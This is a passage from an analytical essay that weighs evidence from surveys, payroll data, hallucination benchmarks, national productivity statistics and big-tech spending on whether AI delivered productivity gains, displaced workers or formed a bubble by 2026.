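Executives are better placed than workers to see whether AI has helped the firm as a whole. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, which ran from November 2025 to January 2026, 89% of executives said AI had had no effect on their firm's sales per employee over the previous three years. That period includes all of 2024, so this is some of the best evidence for Acemoglu's claim about productivity. The same executives expected only modest productivity gains from AI over the next three years, of 1.4% overall and 2.25% among the Americans.

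American finance chiefs were more positive. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 750 of them for *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, and on average they credited AI with raising labour productivity by 1.8% in 2025. The same executives' answers about AI's effect on revenue and staffing implied smaller gains, of about 0.8% in finance and other high-skill services and 0.4% in manufacturing, construction and low-skill services. The researchers think this is probably because revenue takes time to catch up. Or the finance chiefs may have overestimated AI's benefits, as the developers in METR's study did. A single survey isn't enough to establish which explanation is right.

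The average gain can be 1.8% even if nine firms in ten report no effect, because a few enthusiastic firms can pull up the average. McKinsey, which sells AI advice and has no obvious reason to play down the benefits, found a similar gap between people and firms. In its survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, August 2026), 80% of respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% credited it with any effect on their organisation's operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier.

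This evidence supports the prediction that 2024 would bring no huge productivity gains, but not the idea that AI was useless. A firm that learned to use AI in 2024 might see the benefit in 2027.

### Did AI displace workers?

In two Census Bureau surveys, about 95% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment over the previous six months. Tabarrok reports that around the start of 2024, 2.8% said AI had increased employment, 2.6% said it had reduced it and 94.6% reported no change. Two years later, 95.7% reported no change. The surveys miss most of 2024, and a firm that stopped hiring graduates because of AI might still have reported no change.

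Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations in 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to government records of pay and hours, which don't depend on managers' memories, and compared chatbot users with non-users before and after chatbots arrived. Users saved about 3% of their working time, but neither their earnings nor their hours changed significantly in any of the occupations, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Chatbots had also created new tasks for about 8% of workers, such as teachers checking whether pupils had used ChatGPT for their homework.

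American payroll data look worse for young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) examined records from ADP, a payroll company that covers millions of workers. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work. Employment of older people in the same occupations held steady or grew. The decline was concentrated in jobs where people mainly use AI to automate tasks and did not appear in jobs where AI mainly assists people.

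These results can both be right, because the Danish study mostly follows people who already had the jobs, while the American one finds the damage among people trying to get them. That would also fit the customer-support experiment, in which novices gained the most from AI. If software gives a beginner much of what an experienced colleague knows, an employer may need fewer beginners.

It is less certain that AI caused the American decline. The estimate accounts for shocks that hit a whole firm, so a general hiring freeze at a struggling company can't explain the result. But technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then stopped, and interest rates rose. Both changes may have hit junior programmers harder than anyone else. The decline also starts around the launch of ChatGPT, yet in September 2023 fewer than 4% of American businesses were using AI to produce goods or services.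 AI could plausibly account for a growing part of the gap by 2025 even if it didn't cause the initial decline.

Finance chiefs expect somewhat more displacement. Baslandze and colleagues calculate that AI will reduce American employment by less than 0.4% in 2026. Fortune (2026) put this at about 502,000 jobs, nine times the number of layoffs employers attributed to AI in 2025. Managers have overestimated such cuts before. In McKinsey's survey, the share expecting AI to shrink their workforce was about double the share that reported a decline a year later.

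The evidence that AI displaced workers in 2024 is thin, and it is strongest for young people in a few occupations. This weakens the case that 2024 was a year of so-so automation. The modest productivity gains came mostly from AI that helped people with part of their work, and firms kept nearly all of those people.

### Hallucinations

Acemoglu's claim that hallucinations had no quick fix was tested in 2024, when companies were already selling retrieval as one. A retrieval system looks up relevant documents before answering, so it doesn't have to rely on what it absorbed in training. Some legal publishers advertised research tools built this way as free of hallucinations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to the leading products and found that they hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. That was better than GPT-4 without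 retrieval, but lawyers still couldn't safely file the output unchecked. Some errors were hard to spot because the tool cited a real case that did not support its point.

AI models did no better on general knowledge. In October 2024 OpenAI released SimpleQA, a test of more than 4,000 short factual questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38% right and 61% wrong, and declined to answer only 1%. The designers chose questions that language models tend to get wrong, so the 61% doesn't measure how often ordinary users got wrong answers. But the results show that a leading model in late 2024 usually guessed when it couldn't answer correctly, instead of declining to respond.

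Models have since become better at declining to answer instead of guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares two small OpenAI models on the same test. The older one, o4-mini, answered 75% of the questions incorrectly, while GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 26% incorrectly. The newer model's share of correct answers was slightly lower, at 22% against 24%, so nearly all of the improvement came from declining to answer, which it did 52% of the time. This helps businesses because a missing answer is easier to deal with than a convincing false one, but somebody still has to find the correct answer.

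AI assistants still made serious mistakes in 2025. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC (2025) had journalists from 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers to news questions. They found a significant problem in 45% of the answers and major inaccuracies, including invented details, in 20%. The 20% is the better measure of hallucination because the 45% includes bad sourcing, but even the 20% includes outdated information.

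Joaquin objected in January 2024 that developers would address the root of the problem. They did make progress, and a firm that tried a chatbot in 2024 and gave up should probably try again. But nobody found a method that year that reduced errors to the level of a careful human worker across ordinary uses, and Acemoglu had claimed only that there was "no quick fix".

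## What national statistics and company accounts show

### Productivity growth since 2023

American productivity grew unusually fast in 2024, the year Acemoglu expected AI to disappoint. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that output per hour grew 3.2% that year, compared with 2.0% in 2023 and 2.3% in 2025. The figures cover nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. The 2024 rate matches growth during the computer boom of the late 1990s, one of the yardsticks for "huge" gains, so the forecast would have failed if AI had caused most of the acceleration.

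The TFP figures in the table come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total factor productivity, 2025* (2026).

| Period | Growth in output per hour | TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2.0% | |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| 2025 | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | |
| Average, 2007–2019 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Average since 1947 | 2.2% | |

Output per hour rose 2.1% over four quarters. This is a better guide than the annualised rise of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, because single quarters vary a lot. The 2.1% rise is ordinary by post-war standards and looks like a revival only when compared with the weak years before the pandemic.

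TFP growth in 2024 was more than twice what Acemoglu expects AI to add in a decade. But TFP also grew in years when hardly anyone used AI, so AI may not explain the 2024 growth. Growth roughly halved in 2025 even as more businesses adopted AI, which would be surprising if AI had been the main cause. The TFP release predates a September 2026 revision that raised growth in output per hour by 0.2 points in both years, so the TFP figures may rise a little too.

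### Why the totals can't isolate AI

The national accounts do not list AI separately, so economists have to infer its effect. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, which uses industry data from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, finds in its main model that AI raises productivity. The result is less robust under different assumptions about when AI became widespread.

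Business cycles also affect output per hour. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* explains that firms often come out of a downturn with more staff hours than they need. When they cut those hours, output per hour rises without any new technology.

Revisions to growth figures can be as large as the effect economists are looking for. Quartz (2026) reported in June that a revision had lowered the first-quarter growth rate from 0.8% to 0.3%. A later revision raised the second-quarter rate from 1.4% to 2.1%. If AI adds a tenth of a percentage point a year, economists won't be able to detect it in any single release.

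International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026) reports an analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, which found that growth in output per hour rose from 1.5% a year in 2005–2022 to 2.5% between early 2023 and mid-2026. Extra capital and heavier use of existing workers and equipment contributed 1.3 points a year in the later period, nearly double their earlier contribution. That increase accounts for roughly 0.6 points of the one-point rise and leaves about 0.4 for everything else, including AI. AI could have contributed more than 0.4 points, because some of the investment was in AI.

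Building data centres raises GDP, and therefore output per hour, whether or not anyone uses the computers well, but the effect seems to be small. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the Harvard economist Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026, or 0.6% including the accompanying rise in share prices. Data-centre spending was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about one percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Goldman's chief economist, Jan Hatzius, made the same argument about 2025 in Tom's Guide's *AI contributed 'basically zero' to the US economy last year*, saying that much of the spending adds to the GDP of Taiwan and South Korea instead. Furman also dates the start of the boom to mid-2024, too late to explain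 much of that year's 3.2%.

### Who credits AI with the gains

The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, a co-author of the customer-support study, makes the best-known case that AI's effects already show in national statistics. In February 2026, he pointed out that the government had cut its estimate of 2025 job growth from 584,000 to 181,000, while the economy kept growing at a healthy pace (Fortune, 2026). The same output from fewer workers means higher productivity, and he estimated that productivity grew 2.7% in 2025. The official figure is now 2.3%. The Decoder's *Stanford's Brynjolfsson sees AI boosting US productivity* describes the data as noisy and causation as hard to prove, and reports that he co-founded an AI consulting firm. A bigger problem for his argument is that productivity grew faster in 2024 than in 2025, even though less AI was in use.

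Suppose the firms using AI employed a tenth of the workforce. By a rough calculation, they would have needed to raise their output per hour by about 10% that year, on top of their normal growth, to lift national growth from its long-run 2.2% to 3.2%. Yet when Yotzov and colleagues asked executives about the previous three years, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on sales per employee.

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far, and that the recent pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. They still think large and lasting effects are likely.

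Furman gives one of the more optimistic readings of the data so far. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes his estimate that AI may have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. If all of that came after the start of 2023, the gain is about 0.14 points a year, within the 0.11 to 0.16 points implied by Acemoglu's GDP forecast. But Furman expects much larger gains from here on, with productivity growth settling at around 2.5% a year instead of 1.5%. Over a decade, that would add roughly 10% to output per hour, compared with the 1.1% to 1.6% implied by Acemoglu, a difference big enough to show up even in noisy statistics.

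Ilian Mihov, a sceptic at the business school INSEAD, told the same outlet that the productivity gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP, and that TFP had since turned negative. He seems to be wrong about 2024, when TFP accounted for half of the growth in output per hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' March figures. He spoke in July 2026, before the bureau published figures for two stronger quarters.

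### The argument that gains come late

Those who defend AI against weak statistics usually argue that new technologies take a long time to raise productivity. Companies spent heavily on computers from the 1970s to the 1990s with little visible improvement in efficiency, a puzzle known as the productivity paradox, and the boom came only afterwards. Electric motors were also slow to show benefits, because factories had to reorganise before they could make good use of them. Fortune (2026) used the computer precedent in May to suggest that a historic surge might already have begun, and cited Federal Reserve researchers who warned that such periods are usually obvious only in hindsight. Baily and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity but note that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to integrate.

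Productivity can even fall at first. If a firm with 100 employees hires five more to work out how to use AI, and sells no more than before, its output per worker drops by nearly 5%. If the five succeed, productivity later rises above its old level. Economists call this a J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Furman thinks some firms are in the dip now, most have not seriously started, and perhaps 10% have already made significant gains.

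The argument is plausible but hard to test early, because today's statistics can look the same whether a technology will bring economic gains in ten years or never. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, looked for signs of AI in the profit margins of large companies other than the big technology firms and found none. He left open whether a J-curve was delaying the effect.

Acemoglu's forecast for 2024 holds either way. A delay would weaken his estimate for the decade only if the gains arrived before the mid-2030s.

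### What technology companies spent

Investors did not scale back their hopes in 2024 or afterwards. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, tracks the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta from their quarterly results. Those figures imply that the four spent about $250 billion in 2024, an average of $62 billion a quarter. They spent about $114 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and more than $210 billion in the same quarter of 2026. They also raised their spending plans for 2026 during the year.

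| Company | Planned 2026 spending, as of January | As of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $640 billion or more | $720–740 billion |

Not all of this spending is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses. But Furman puts spending on data centres and the equipment in them at about $840 billion a year across the whole economy, or 2.5% of GDP, a larger share than the telecoms boom of the late 1990s reached.

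This is strong evidence against one version of the January prediction, that people would lower their expectations. It doesn't show whether AI makes anyone more productive, because a company can be wrong to spend $200 billion.

The four companies' combined free cash flow, which is the cash left after running costs and investments, fell to $62 billion in the year to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta had negative free cash flow in the latest quarter. Part of Alphabet's $9.1 billion shortfall came from a European Commission fine and from building up stocks of its own AI chips for sale, so the figure overstates the strain from data centres. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny*, reports that investors are watching for when the spending begins to generate returns.

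### Who is paying for AI

By September 2024 Acemoglu had moved on to revenue, arguing that AI products did not earn enough to justify the investment. The chipmaker Nvidia has since had revenue of $81.6 billion in a single quarter, $75.2 billion of it from data centres, according to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026). That doesn't answer his objection, because Nvidia's sales are largely other technology companies' capital expenditure. Nvidia books the revenue when a cloud company buys its chips, whether or not anyone ever rents them.

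Payments by the people and businesses that use AI are a better test. Carollo and colleagues report that AI model makers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Amazon expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. Meta's position is weaker. It says its Muse AI is very expensive to run and expects it to make a profit once running costs have fallen more than tenfold and revenue has grown.

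So more customers are paying than Acemoglu expected. But a subscription shows only that the buyer hopes for a benefit, and revenue has to be large as well as growing to cover costs. Alphabet says about 65% of its technical investment goes on servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years. If it invests $200 billion in 2026, nearly all of it technical, it will buy about $130 billion of this equipment, which will lose nearly $22 billion in value each year. Alphabet must also pay for electricity, staff and buildings, and it plans to invest significantly more in 2027.

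### Is it a bubble?

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected future profits can't justify. In the standard model, that part has to keep growing for the bubble to last. If investors want a return of 8% a year, someone who knowingly overpays by $100 for a share needs a buyer who will overpay by $108 a year later. Nobody can observe expected profits directly, so a share that looks too expensive may be mispriced, or the analyst may have left out profits from a business that does not exist yet.

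The case for a bubble is that spending and share prices have outpaced returns. According to Furman, seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of the American stock market since ChatGPT's launch, and their combined value has more than tripled while the rest of the market rose by about half. Wang and Chen point out that spending in some parts of the industry has grown faster than sales, and they warn about circular financing, in which AI companies and their suppliers fund one another. On 23 July 2026, the seven largest technology companies lost about $800 billion of market value after Alphabet and Tesla reported strong sales but negative free cash flow.

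The case against calling AI a bubble is that the biggest companies have real customers and high profit margins, which many internet firms of the late 1990s never had. Wang and Chen conclude that AI is a real technological revolution with "localized bubble dynamics". They see the greatest danger in highly valued private model developers, application companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. This seems more accurate than calling all or none of the industry a bubble. On this view, a crash in one part would not show that the rest was worthless, just as search and online shopping became central to the economy despite the dot-com crash.

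Acemoglu's October 2024 warning has had mixed results. One of his scenarios was a crash around late 2025, but that date passed and the companies went on to nearly double their spending. His other scenario, a frenzy lasting for years, fits better so far. It is still unclear whether the money is being wasted, because the companies have until about 2030 to recover the cost of servers they bought in 2024.

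There are signs that AI is squeezing out other investment, which is a loss even if the data centres eventually become profitable. Private investment excluding computers, communications equipment and data centres fell from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%, and spending on new factories dropped by 22% in a year. Furman explains that the boom pushes up interest rates, which hurts sectors such as housing, but AI may not be the main reason for the fall in factory building.

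The Fed's model suggests that if the boom ended and AI shares lost their gains, American growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year and a quarter point lower the year after. That would be unpleasant but well short of a recession. The model may underestimate the damage, since it treats a bust as roughly a boom in reverse, and financial panics often do more harm than that.

### The duopoly that did not form

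In a lecture on competition policy, Acemoglu also raised the possibility that two groups, Google and the partnership of Microsoft and OpenAI, might come to dominate the large models on which other companies build, because such models take enormous resources to develop. He worried less about high prices than about the direction of research. He feared that the two groups would keep steering AI towards replacing workers and would block alternatives that did not suit their business.

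It has not happened so far. Carollo and colleagues name five leading American developers in 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX/xAI. Chinese companies also offer capable models that anyone can download, although fewer than 6% of the American businesses in Ramp's data use platforms associated with such models. The field may be wider partly because better methods make models about three times more efficient each year, so a newcomer can match last year's leader for much less money.

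Acemoglu was right, however, about the resources needed to build leading models. Training one can take tens of thousands of chips, and developers without their own data centres have to rent capacity from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Five companies competing to build models is better than two, but several of them depend on the same few companies for computing capacity.
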